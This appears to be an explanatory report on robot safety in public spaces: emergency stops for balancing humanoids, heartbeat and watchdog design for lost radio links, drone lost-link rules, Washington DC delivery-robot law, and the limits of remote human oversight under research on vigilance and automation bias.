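It is not clear whether the robot had a stop button. The American Bazaar said it was probably an AgiBot X2 and might have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one viewer of the video asked why there was no big red button on its back. Either the robot had no button, which was a fault in the design or in the choice of robot, or it had one and whoever put it among diners failed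 to make sure that the staff could use it. In either case, three people beside the robot could not stop it with a single action.

Jacobs also mentions a humanoid in Macau that startled an elderly woman and was escorted away by police. Nobody was injured in either incident. Two viral videos are little evidence of how often staff lose control of humanoids, but the number of machines is growing quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to an official cited by Global Times (2026).

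### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A red button on the robot's back could also have made the robot fall. A standing humanoid keeps its balance by adjusting its joints many times a second, so it collapses when a category 0 stop removes the force from every joint at once. A robot with four wheels on the ground stays upright without power.

Suppose a humanoid that weighs 60 kg and is 1.7 metres tall falls over, and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. The fall releases about 470 joules, more than eight times the kinetic energy of the example delivery robot at full speed. The humanoid can land on anyone or anything within about 1.7 metres, including the person who has just pressed the button on its back. In Cupertino, a table with boiling broth on it would have been within that distance.

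This conflicts with two of ISO's rules. An emergency stop has to stop dangerous movements "without creating additional hazards", and people must be able to decide to use it without considering its effects. A button does not meet the second rule if an employee has to check where the robot will fall before pressing it. The standard exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce, but a maker could not easily claim this exemption for a humanoid that is swinging its arms at people.

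Designers have several ways to make the stop safer:

- **Kneel, then cut the power.** The robot lowers itself to a crouch or a kneeling position, and the safety controller removes the power once it is stable. This is a category 1 stop. It fits ISO's text well, since ISO allows a predetermined shutdown sequence.
- **Stop the arms first.** The robot cuts power to its arms at once and keeps its legs working until it has knelt. The arms are what hit people in a dance, though a limp arm may drop whatever it is holding.
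- **Slow the collapse.** If the electronics connect the windings of each motor together, the motor resists being turned even without a power supply. The robot then sinks instead of dropping, but may still topple sideways.
- **Remove the need to balance.** A humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base can stop like any other wheeled robot. It cannot climb stairs.

Kneeling is the most attractive of these options for a robot that has to walk, but it relies on the joints, sensors and software that may have caused the emergency. If a knee motor has failed, the robot cannot kneel. A robot that needs two seconds to kneel can also strike or trap someone in that time, so the safety controller needs a timer that cuts the power even if the robot has not finished. If the timer cuts the power early, the robot falls, as it would in a category 0 stop.

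*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, including control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls. It also found that safety standards lag behind the technology, and standards for robots that balance are still unfinished. Until a maker can show that its robot kneels reliably, the simplest protection is to keep people farther from a standing humanoid than it is tall. The stop button should be on a nearby wall or in an employee's hand, not on the robot. Haidilao's staff reduced the distance when they moved the robot up to a table.

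### Should any passer-by be able to stop a robot?

A public stop button lets bystanders stop a robot that is endangering someone. If a sweeping machine pins a person's foot against a wall, a passer-by may be the only one within reach, and the control centre may not know that anything is wrong. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, recommends emergency stops at every position where someone might need one. Around a sidewalk robot, that means wherever the public walks, rather than fixed work positions as in a factory. The cleaning robot that Lynskey saw at Zurich Airport had several buttons within reach of travellers.

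A button cannot prevent most collisions. If a passer-by takes three seconds to notice the danger, find the button and press it, the example robot travels 4.5 metres in that time, and someone behind it would have to run to catch up. The button is useful mainly after contact, when the robot is pushing against someone or has caught their clothing, and in slow emergencies such as smoke from the battery.

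A thief does not need an emergency stop button to stop a delivery robot, because the robot already stops for anyone who stands in front of it. This weakens the objection that the button would make theft easier. The lid can stay locked during an emergency stop, and the spring brake makes the robot harder to roll away, although two people could still carry it.

Pranks are a more serious objection because the button latches. A robot that someone has been blocking drives on when the person walks away, but after an emergency stop it has to wait for someone to release the button. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 makes ten trips a day and someone presses the button for fun once in every thousand trips, ten robots are stranded each day. At half an hour per visit, releasing them takes five hours of work, which a company of this size can afford. Stranded robots can also obstruct other people, for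 example when a prankster stops one on a kerb ramp or a railway crossing.

ISO requires a human to reset the button, but a company could let passers-by do this too, since releasing the button does not restart the machine. Remote staff could then check the cameras and send the start command. This shortens the wait, but a camera may not show a child's hand under the robot, and someone might release the button while another person is still trapped. Another compromise is a public button that triggers a protective stop of perhaps a minute and alerts the remote staff, who can extend the stop. This button would not be an emergency stop under ISO 13850, and the maker should not colour and label it like one.

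People also have to recognise the button. Emergency stop buttons are red, on a yellow background where possible, and many people know them from escalators. On a robot the size of a suitcase, the button is near knee height, where a passer-by may not see it and a toddler can reach it easily. A shroud prevents accidental presses but makes the button harder to find and to press with a stiff or injured hand.

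Whether a robot needs a real emergency stop that passers-by can press, or only a temporary one, should depend on how much harm it can do after first contact. A street sweeper or a large cleaning machine can crush or drag someone, so it needs a real emergency stop on every accessible side, and its operator should accept that some people will press it as a prank. For a 50 kg delivery robot that stops on contact, a temporary stop is probably enough, provided that the contact sensor is reliable. Passers-by cannot reach a driverless taxi in traffic, so for them the choice mostly matters after the taxi has stopped.

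### China's "emotional kill switch"

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and they could turn off a robot's "emotional mode" with one touch, Global Times reported. The standard is one of nine planned, and the drafters have 18 months to write it, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). AgiBot, the probable maker of the Cupertino robot, is taking part.

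Some of the press called the one-touch control a kill switch. Head Topics used the phrase in the headline *China Proposes Emotional Kill Switch for Humanoid Robots*, and its article *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* refers to a "one-click kill switch".

A person triggers the control with a single action, as with an emergency stop. However, it overrides only the robot's emotional behaviour, and its purpose is to limit emotional dependence, which develops over weeks and is not an emergency in ISO's sense. The press reports do not mention whether the mode stays off until someone deliberately restores it. Most importantly, the control does not stop motion, so a robot carrying a tray or swinging its arms could keep moving after its emotional mode is switched off. The control is also not a protective stop, because the user triggers it, not the robot's safety system.

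The term "kill switch" is loose enough to include a control that stops a robot from sounding affectionate, which is a good reason not to put the term on the robot. A nurse who sees a humanoid squeezing a patient too hard might press a button with that label and expect the arms to let go, but the robot would stop sounding affectionate and might keep squeezing.

Even a real emergency stop needs careful design here. If the arms have spring-applied brakes, cutting the power locks them around the patient. Without brakes, the arms and legs go limp, and the robot may fall on the patient. ISO's rule that an emergency stop must not impair the release of trapped people suggests that the arms should open first, then the robot should kneel, and the power should go off last. The ministry's package also includes standards for mechanical and electrical safety, where such a requirement would fit naturally.

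## What a robot does when it loses its link

When a robot's radio link fails, the fleet company can no longer stop it remotely, look through its cameras or respond to its requests. Engineers call this loss of link, meaning that the robot no longer receives valid messages from its control centre. This can happen even when the robot's radio has a strong signal.

### How links fail

When the link fails completely, the robot receives no messages, perhaps because it has driven into an underpass or a phone mast has lost power. This is the easiest failure to detect, although the robot has to wait a moment to distinguish it from an ordinary gap between messages.

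A slow link delivers messages late. Suppose a crowd leaving a stadium overloads the local mast, and every message takes a second to arrive. A remote driver sees a child step out a second after it happens, and the order to brake takes another second to reach the robot. The example robot travels 3 metres in those two seconds, and further while the driver reacts.

Some links deliver stale or corrupted messages. Network equipment queues messages it cannot pass on, so when a link recovers, the robot may receive several seconds of old commands at once. One may be an order to drive on, sent when the sidewalk was still clear. Interference can also alter a message, for example by changing a speed of 0.5 metres per second to 1.5.

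The hardest failure to notice is one where the radio and the phone network still work, but the program in the data centre that should process the robot's messages has frozen. Other equipment there may keep acknowledging the messages, so the link appears to the robot to be working.

A link can also fail in one direction only. Video from the robot needs far more capacity than commands to it, so the picture may freeze while steering commands still get through. A remote driver who hasn't noticed is then steering by an outdated picture. The control station should itself check how old the picture is, and blank the screen and stop sending commands when it is too old.

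### Heartbeat and watchdog

A heartbeat is a short message sent at fixed intervals to prove that a link and its sender are working. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a set response when heartbeats stop arriving. With ten heartbeats a second and a timeout of half a second, they could work together like this:

1. The control centre writes a heartbeat with a sequence number, one higher than the last, and a time stamp from its clock. It then adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message.
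2. The robot repeats the calculation. If its result differs from the checksum, something has altered the message on the way, and the robot discards it.
3. The robot compares the sequence number with the last one it accepted. It discards a message with the same or a lower number, which is either a repeat or out of order. A jump from 41 to 44 shows that two messages are missing.
4. The robot compares the time stamp with its own clock and discards the message if it is more than, say, 0.3 seconds old.
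5. If the message passes all these checks, the robot sets the watchdog back to 0.5 seconds.
6. The watchdog counts down all the time. If it reaches zero, it triggers the response, for example a protective stop.

A message that fails a check does not reset the timer, so a link that delivers only damaged or outdated messages has the same effect as a lost link. Each check catches faults that the others miss. For example, old commands released from a queue have correct checksums and arrive in the right order, so only the time stamp check detects them.

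A randomly damaged message will still match a 16-bit checksum about once in 65,000 times, and a 32-bit checksum about once in four billion. Checksums also don't stop forgery, because a forger can calculate one as easily as the control centre can, so messages need authentication as well.

Time stamps work only if the two clocks agree. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, which would use up the 0.3-second allowance within hours. Satellite signals can correct the robot's clock, but not reliably between tall buildings. To avoid relying on matched clocks, the robot can send the control centre a random number, which the control centre copies into the next heartbeat. The robot then measures the round trip on its own clock.

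The watchdog has to run on the robot, because a stop command from the control centre would have to travel over the failed link. Staff still need a timer in the control centre to alert them when a robot has lost contact. The robot's watchdog belongs in the safety controller or another separate circuit, because a timer inside the main software would freeze if that software crashed.

For a heartbeat to reveal a failed server, the program that does the work must send it, and only after completing a round of that work. If a separate relay sends the heartbeats, they keep arriving after the server has frozen. A remote driving station can go further and send a heartbeat only when a new image has reached the driver's screen.

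### Choosing the timeout

In the worst case, the link fails just after a heartbeat has reset the watchdog. The robot then continues at its full speed v for the whole timeout T, and for the reaction time r that its electronics need to apply the brakes. After that it needs the usual braking distance at a braking rate a. The total is:

distance = v(T + r) + v²/2a

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a timeout of 0.5 seconds, the example robot travels 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.56, or about 1.6 metres, before stopping. A timeout of 2 seconds increases this to about 3.9 metres. Braking accounts for only 0.56 metres of either distance, so stronger brakes would hardly help.

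A very short timeout can cause false stops when the network drops a few messages. Suppose the link loses 5% of heartbeats, independently at random, and the robot stops after three misses in a row. The chance of losing three given heartbeats is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. At ten heartbeats a second, the control centre sends 36,000 an hour, so the robot makes about four false stops an hour. If it stops only after five misses in a row, the chance falls to about one in three million, and the robot makes about one false stop in a hundred hours.

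If 1,000 robots work eight hours a day, they will make about 34,000 false stops a day with a timeout of 0.3 seconds and about 85 with a timeout of 0.5 seconds. Each extra missed message that a robot tolerates makes false stops 20 times rarer and adds only 15 centimetres to its stopping distance. On these assumptions, the 0.5-second timeout is clearly better.

But losses on mobile networks come in bursts rather than independently, because whatever blocks one message, such as a building or a switch between masts, usually blocks the next few too. Suppose the link still loses 5% of its messages, but all in one-second blackouts, one every 20 seconds. The robot then has 180 blackouts an hour, each long enough to trigger a stop whether the limit is three missed messages or five.

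| Timeout | Distance to standstill | False stops per hour, independent losses | False stops per hour, one-second blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s (three misses) | 1.3 m | About 4 | 180 |
| 0.5 s (five misses) | 1.6 m | About 0.01 | 180 |
| 2 s (twenty misses) | 3.9 m | Practically none | None |

The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a timeout. A fleet company needs to drive its routes at different times of day and record how long gaps in the connection last. If most gaps last less than a second and the rest last minutes, a timeout of just over a second prevents most false stops, and a longer one prevents few more.

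A second radio on another operator's network can fill many gaps, but it does not help if both operators rent space on the same mast or if the fault is in the fleet company's server.

The robot can also respond in two stages. If the example robot slows to half speed after half a second without a signal and stops after two seconds, it travels about 2.5 metres instead of 3.9. A one-second loss of signal then causes a brief slowdown, which few pedestrians would notice.

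When the link returns, the robot should discard old commands and wait for a few seconds of steady heartbeats before it moves. Without the wait, a robot at the edge of a mast's coverage would stop and start repeatedly.

### Stop, find a safe spot, finish or return

The right response depends on how much the robot needs the link to move safely. A robot steered by a remote driver may have no other way to avoid people, so nobody is in control while it travels the 1.6 or 3.9 metres. A robot that detects obstacles by itself still brakes for a child during that time, so it can safely use a longer timeout and has more choices afterwards.

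| Default after loss of link | What the robot must be able to do alone | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Brake | It may stop on a crossing, a kerb ramp or a railway track |
| Reach a safe spot, then wait | Avoid people, find its position and leave a crossing | It makes a manoeuvre that nobody can watch or cancel |
| Finish the trip | Everything on the rest of the route, including unexpected obstacles | It may drive for a long time without anyone able to stop it remotely |
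| Return | Everything on the route back | It crosses the same roads again, and the customer gets no food |

A remotely driven robot with no automation of its own can only stop in place when it loses its link. It should therefore stay off railway crossings and wide roads unless an employee is walking beside it.

The argument for letting a self-driving robot finish its trip without a link is that remote staff send it no messages for much of the time. If they would have sent none during a five-minute outage, the outage does not change how the robot drives. But it does prevent them from seeing that the robot has caught someone's coat or become stuck on a track. They would then depend on a passer-by to report the problem, as an Uber Eats driver reportedly did in Miami.

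For most sidewalk robots, the best default seems to be reaching a safe spot and waiting there. This limits how long the robot moves unsupervised and keeps it from stopping in the road. The default needs an exception for places where the company has measured a short gap in coverage, such as an underpass, because stopping there would keep the robot out of contact. The robot can instead drive through if it has sensed a clear way ahead, or go back to the last spot where the link worked. Going back a few metres is usually more useful than returning to the depot.

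Some robots need a person's approval before they cross a road. If the link fails before the approval arrives, the robot has to wait on the sidewalk. If the link fails when the robot is halfway across, the robot should finish crossing as long as its sensors still work. The approval should therefore cover the whole crossing and expire after a few seconds if the robot has not set off.

### Braking in traffic

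Developers of remotely driven cars often program them to brake to a standstill as soon as the link fails. Brettin, Braun and colleagues argue in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) that this can be unsafe because the driver behind has no warning. That driver can see a red light or a pedestrian ahead and expect the car in front to brake, but can't see that it has lost its connection.

They tested the argument on about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another, taken from drone recordings of a straight city street with a 50 km/h limit. For each moment, they simulated the front vehicle losing its link and braking at 3.41 metres per second squared or half that rate. The driver behind reacted after a set delay and could brake at up to 3.41 metres per second squared. The ranges in the table come from two models of how that driver brakes.

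| Reaction time of the driver behind | Share of scenes ending in a collision, normal braking | Share of scenes ending in a collision, half-strength braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Brettin and colleagues emphasise that these figures are shares of simulated scenes, not crash rates. Many of the scenes are consecutive video frames of the same two vehicles. The simulation does not account for how often links fail or for automatic emergency braking, which many newer cars have.

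The percentages make the result look more surprising than it is. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear car hits the front one whenever the gap between them, in seconds, is shorter than the rear driver's reaction time. The simulation therefore mostly shows that many city drivers follow less than two seconds behind the car in front. That is enough to establish the researchers' only claim, that braking is not automatically safe.

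Gentler braking makes a car less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something ahead. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 3.41 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, and at half that rate it needs about 56, with nobody steering. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the remote driver's screen shows the path the car would take if the link failed at that moment, and the driver has to keep that path clear. A long corridor forces the driver to go slowly, but shortening it requires harder braking, which again raises the risk of being hit from behind. Someone can also step into the corridor after the link has failed.

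On a sidewalk the corridor is more practical. With a half-second timeout, the example robot's corridor is only 1.6 metres long.

Regulators have left much of this open. German rules for remote driving require a minimal risk manoeuvre system separate from automatic emergency braking, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the rules do not specify what the system must be able to do. The UK's Law Commission noted that other traffic might hit a stopped car from behind and left developers to show that their systems are safe enough.

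Companies currently choose areas for remote driving mainly because they have a good network. In a second paper from the same university in Braunschweig, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider a sufficiently reliable link almost impossible to guarantee. They would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built for that purpose.

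In one example, a self-driving car reaches roadworks it cannot handle and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the link fails partway through, the car is left without guidance in a place its automation was not designed for. The car might hit a construction worker or brake so hard that another car runs into it.

The proposal could still allow remote help where cars need it most. Finding a safe place to stop among the cones is easier than driving all the way through them, so a car might manage the stop even if it could not complete the drive. The paper, a preprint with a co-author at the remote-driving company Vay, describes a design concept and does not measure how well such a system works. Its principle also suits sidewalk robots. A good phone signal on the far side of a six-lane road does not justify sending a robot across if it could not finish crossing alone.

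### The law in Washington, DC

Washington, DC law sets out what a robot must do when it loses its link. The city's online legal code contains two differing sections on the subject, with nearly identical titles.

Section 50-1555 of the D.C. Code, *Personal delivery device operation*, comes from a pilot programme that began in 2016 and allowed each company up to five robots. The section required a robot to alert its operator if its technology failed or it lost communication. The operator then had to take direct control. If that was impossible, the robot had to stop safely off the roadway, and its owner had to remove it within 24 hours.

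The D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Act of 2018* repealed the pilot law, including section 50-1555, as of 31 December 2018. It also created the section now in force, D.C. Code section 50-110.03, *Operation of a personal delivery device*. This section keeps the pilot law's sequence of an alert, an attempt at human control and a stop off the roadway, but the owner must now remove the robot "promptly".

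The sequence makes sense for a broken sensor but is odd for a lost link, because the robot cannot send an alert and its operator cannot take control. The control centre can raise the alert when the robot's heartbeat signals stop, but in practice the robot can only stop off the roadway. Operator control matters when the link is slow or a second network still works. But direct control over a slow link may be worse than no control, and the law sets no limit on the delay.

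The off-roadway stop requires a robot that loses its link in the middle of a crossing to leave the road without help, because braking there does not comply. At 10 miles an hour, the fastest the law allows, the example robot would travel about 8 metres after losing its link before it stopped, even with a half-second timeout. It could lose its link before entering a crossing and still be moving when it reached the middle of the road.

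The Act does not define "off-roadway", and a kerb ramp is arguably off the roadway. However, robots must also not unreasonably interfere with traffic, and the Act counts pedestrians, including wheelchair users, as traffic. A robot that waits on a ramp may break the law even though it has left the road.

"Promptly" could mean much less than 24 hours, but it is harder to enforce because it sets no exact deadline. In *Personal Delivery Devices*, the city's transport department, DDOT, also requires companies to have a process for mechanical malfunctions that includes swift removal if necessary. The rules will soon cover more robots, because the department issued permits to two more companies, one of them Coco, in July 2026. Each may run up to 25 robots during its first three months, according to DDOT's *District Department of Transportation Issues Two Additional Permits for Personal Delivery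 Devices*.

### Why drones need a different answer

A drone's response to a lost link has to include a way to reach the ground, because a drone cannot stop and wait for long. Hovering drains a multirotor drone's battery, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe lost-link procedures as preprogrammed or predetermined, because the pilot cannot choose one once the link is lost.

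A drone that loses its link usually follows a return-to-home procedure. It records its take-off point by satellite positioning. When its watchdog timer runs out, it typically hovers for a few seconds in case the link recovers, then climbs to a preset height, flies back in a straight line and lands. The height has to clear every building and crane on the way, and a drone inspecting the underside of a bridge must not climb at all.

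Wind can make it impossible for a drone to return home after losing its link. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second through the air, with a tailwind of 8, covers 20 metres of ground per second on the way out. Flying back against the same wind, it covers only 4, so returning from a three-minute flight out takes 15 minutes. The drone has to keep checking whether its battery can still get it home, and land somewhere else if not.

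A drone that lands at once avoids the flight back and doesn't need satellite positioning, but it may come down on a road, in water or among people. A company can reduce this danger by choosing landing sites along the route in advance, like the safe spots on a sidewalk robot's map.

Flight termination means deliberately ending the flight, usually by cutting the motors and sometimes by opening a parachute. It is a last resort for a drone that is out of control and heading for an airport or a crowd. Without air resistance, a 2 kg drone falling 60 metres would gain almost 1,200 joules of kinetic energy, about 20 times that of the example robot. A parachute that limits the fall to 5 metres per second reduces this to 25 joules. The termination equipment should be separate from the autopilot, which may have failed, and needs an automatic onboard trigger because a pilot's command may not get through.

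In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires most classes of drone sold for low-risk flights to have a reliable and predictable way of recovering a lost link. If that fails, the drone must end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The manufacturer may choose return-to-home, landing or another method. The lightest drones are exempt.

American rules place more of the duty on the pilot. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules requires the pilot to ensure the drone poses no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. Most commercial drones must also stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the operator has a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Someone can then at least see where a drone that has lost its link is going and warn people below.

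The proposed Part 108 rules would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, removing that protection. Operators would have to ensure good communications coverage, particularly for lost links, and take off from designated sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Controlled access also helps when a drone returns by itself, because the operator can keep strangers away from the landing site. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rules were still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

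## What a human in the loop can and cannot do

Fleet companies and lawmakers often treat a robot's remote operator as a safeguard. How much protection the operator provides depends on what they can see, how long they have to respond and whether they are paying attention.

### Forms of human oversight

With a human in the loop, the robot must wait for a person to approve a given action. For example, a delivery robot might wait at the kerb for permission to cross. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, perhaps because they have fallen asleep. A robot that needs approval then stays at the kerb, while one that is only being watched drives on.

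The human in the loop may be a remote assistant, a remote driver, or an on-site attendant who stands beside the robot or sits in it and can reach its controls or stop button.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies which of these roles their staff perform. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can give information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar arrangements. When a Motional car meets an unfamiliar situation, it stops and proposes a plan, and a remote assistant is in the loop only to approve or replace that plan.

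The distinction between assisting and driving is less clear at the other two companies. Tesla wrote in its letter that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo wrote that nobody can start driving its cars remotely, but in the same letter it described a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle, which comes close to remote driving. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

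After the Miami collision, Coco said its "human safety pilots" monitor its sidewalk robots in real time. If they do, the pilots are on the loop.

### The argument for human oversight

The argument that human oversight makes a robot safe has four premises:

1. A person is available.
2. The person understands the scene.
3. The person can act in time.
4. The person will overrule the robot when it is wrong.

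All four conditions must hold at the same time. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time.

### Is a person available?

About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice Not Control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars will be parked or charging. With 70 on duty around the clock, assistants work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provides 400,000 rides a week, so they can spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride.

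This is enough for the work Waymo describes, in which an assistant answers a query from a car within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. It is far too little for someone to watch each ride, and Waymo does not claim that anyone does.

The average is also a poor guide to busy moments. If many cars request help at once, as they may during a power cut, they have to queue.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and added that its cars resolve most of their requests before an assistant answers. Motional gave a partial figure, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around obstacles,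 but a share of interactions does not measure how often the cars ask for help overall.

### Does the person understand the scene?

A remote assistant depends on the robot's cameras. Suppose a delivery robot has a front camera 50 cm above the ground, with a picture that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees horizontally. At a distance of 10 metres, the picture spans 20 metres, so a hand 10 cm wide takes up about six pixels. The assistant may be unable to tell whether a police officer is waving the robot on or ordering it to stop. If the picture extends 30 degrees below the horizontal, the nearest ground it shows is almost 90 cm ahead, so the assistant cannot see a person's foot under the robot's front edge.

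More cameras reduce the blind spots, but they need a faster link and give the assistant more to look at. The assistant and the software still depend on the same sensors, so a dirty lens can mislead both, whereas an on-site attendant can crouch down and look directly.

People also misread what they can see. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, citing a federal investigation, reports that a remote assistant gave a Waymo car incorrect information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow link had delivered an outdated picture, but their report contains no answer to either question. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local licences, though Waymo trains them in American road rules.

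Every company told Markey that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Waymo provided a video of a car that waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. A car can make that check with its own sensors, but checking an assistant's answer is much harder when the car requests help because its sensor data is unclear. For example, if the assistant wrongly answers that a bus is not loading children, the road ahead may still look clear to the car's sensors.

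### Can the person act in time?

During one second of video delay, the example robot travels 1.5 metres and a driverless taxi at 25 miles an hour travels 11.

Companies report delays of less than a second. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Motional's pictures take 300 milliseconds to reach its staff, and commands take 80 to reach the vehicle. May Mobility's delay is normally 100 to 140 milliseconds each way, but 500 in the worst case. Aurora and Tesla gave Markey no figures. His office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

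For an emergency stop, however, the person's reaction usually takes longer than the transmission. In the table, the assumed delays are 1.5 seconds for someone to recognise a danger and press a key, and another 0.2 seconds for the robot's electronics.

| Who triggers the brakes | Time before the brakes act | Distance to standstill |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own safety system | 0.2 s | 0.9 m |
| A person already watching, 0.15 s delay each way | 2.0 s | 3.6 m |
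| A person already watching, 0.25 s delay each way | 2.2 s | 3.9 m |
| A person already watching, 1 s video delay, 0.1 s for the command | 2.8 s | 4.8 m |
| A person who first needs 5 s to connect, 0.15 s delay each way | 7.0 s | 11.1 m |

Moving the staff from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten the stopping distance by 30 cm, while letting the robot brake by itself shortens it by about 3 metres. Markey's office treats the extra delay from having staff abroad as a serious risk, and it could be one for remote driving. For collision avoidance, the delay matters much less than whether the robot has to wait for a person.

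The five-second case is realistic, since Cruise's assistants took up to five seconds to connect after the San Francisco collision. Waymo has told Markey that its vehicles' requests for help are not meant to avoid collisions in real time, and Zoox does not rely on its staff to prevent collisions either.

Delay still matters when an assistant advises a stationary robot. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in the second it takes for a picture to reach the assistant, so a gap in the traffic may have closed before the assistant approves the crossing. The robot has to check the gap again before it sets off.

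### Will the person overrule the robot?

A person can be available, see clearly and have enough time, and still fail to intervene. Psychologists have studied two causes: fading attention and excessive trust in automation.

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second, for two hours. Occasionally it made a double jump, and they had to press a key. He published the results in 1948. The volunteers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

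In a 1993 experiment on trust in automation by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 24 volunteers used a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers were supposed to catch any engine faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a follow-up experiment, other volunteers had only the engines to watch and caught nearly all the faults. Competing work was therefore part of the problem, which is a reason not to give other tasks to someone who supervises moving robots.

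A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared students who had a computer aid with students who had only the instruments, which were always correct. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed 3%. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

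These volunteers watched dials in a laboratory, whereas remote assistants are trained staff who look at street scenes. The percentages may differ for them, but the pattern is a serious problem for human approval of a reliable robot. If a robot is wrong about one crossing in 1,000 and the assistant catches a third of its mistakes, as in the 1993 experiment, approval reduces dangerous crossings to one in 1,500. That is useful, but a much smaller gain than "a human approves every crossing" implies.

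A human supervisor who is physically present can still be inattentive. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

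Companies try to manage fatigue with breaks and shift limits. May Mobility gives its assistants 10 minutes' rest after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. The performance of Mackworth's volunteers declined within half an hour, so neither schedule would keep someone alert while watching an uneventful screen. The schedules are easier to defend for staff who answer questions, because the questions give them something to do.

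A fleet company could measure over-trust directly by inserting recorded scenes in which the robot's proposal is wrong and counting how many of these proposals its staff reject. Airport security services test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

### Which tasks suit a remote person

**A remote assistant is most useful when the robot has stopped somewhere safe and cannot interpret its surroundings.** For example, roadworks may have closed the sidewalk, or a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. The assistant has time to check several cameras, phone someone or ask a colleague, and a wrong answer does not necessarily cause immediate harm. After a collision, the assistant can call an ambulance, talk to a passenger and keep the vehicle still.

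A remote operator is poorly suited to preventing last-second collisions, because even an attentive one adds nearly 3 metres to the example robot's stopping distance. A remote stop button can still help in slower emergencies, such as when a robot keeps pushing against a fence.

Approving a road crossing falls between these cases. The robot can wait on the sidewalk for an answer, but the answer quickly goes out of date, and a long run of correct proposals encourages the assistant to stop checking. It is better to use approval alongside the robot's own traffic detection than in place of it.

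### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

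Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the danger of relying too much on automation. Awareness helps only modestly, since a person who knows about the danger may still approve the two-hundredth crossing of the day without looking properly.

Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots in public space, however. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved machinery to a list of products that mainly follow their own sector's rules. The European Commission must write matching requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, describes the change as a late and contentious addition.

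Until those requirements apply, a delivery robot's maker has no duty under Article 14, although the Machinery Regulation has its own rule on a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines. The new requirements will cover human oversight, but the Commission has some freedom in how it words them.

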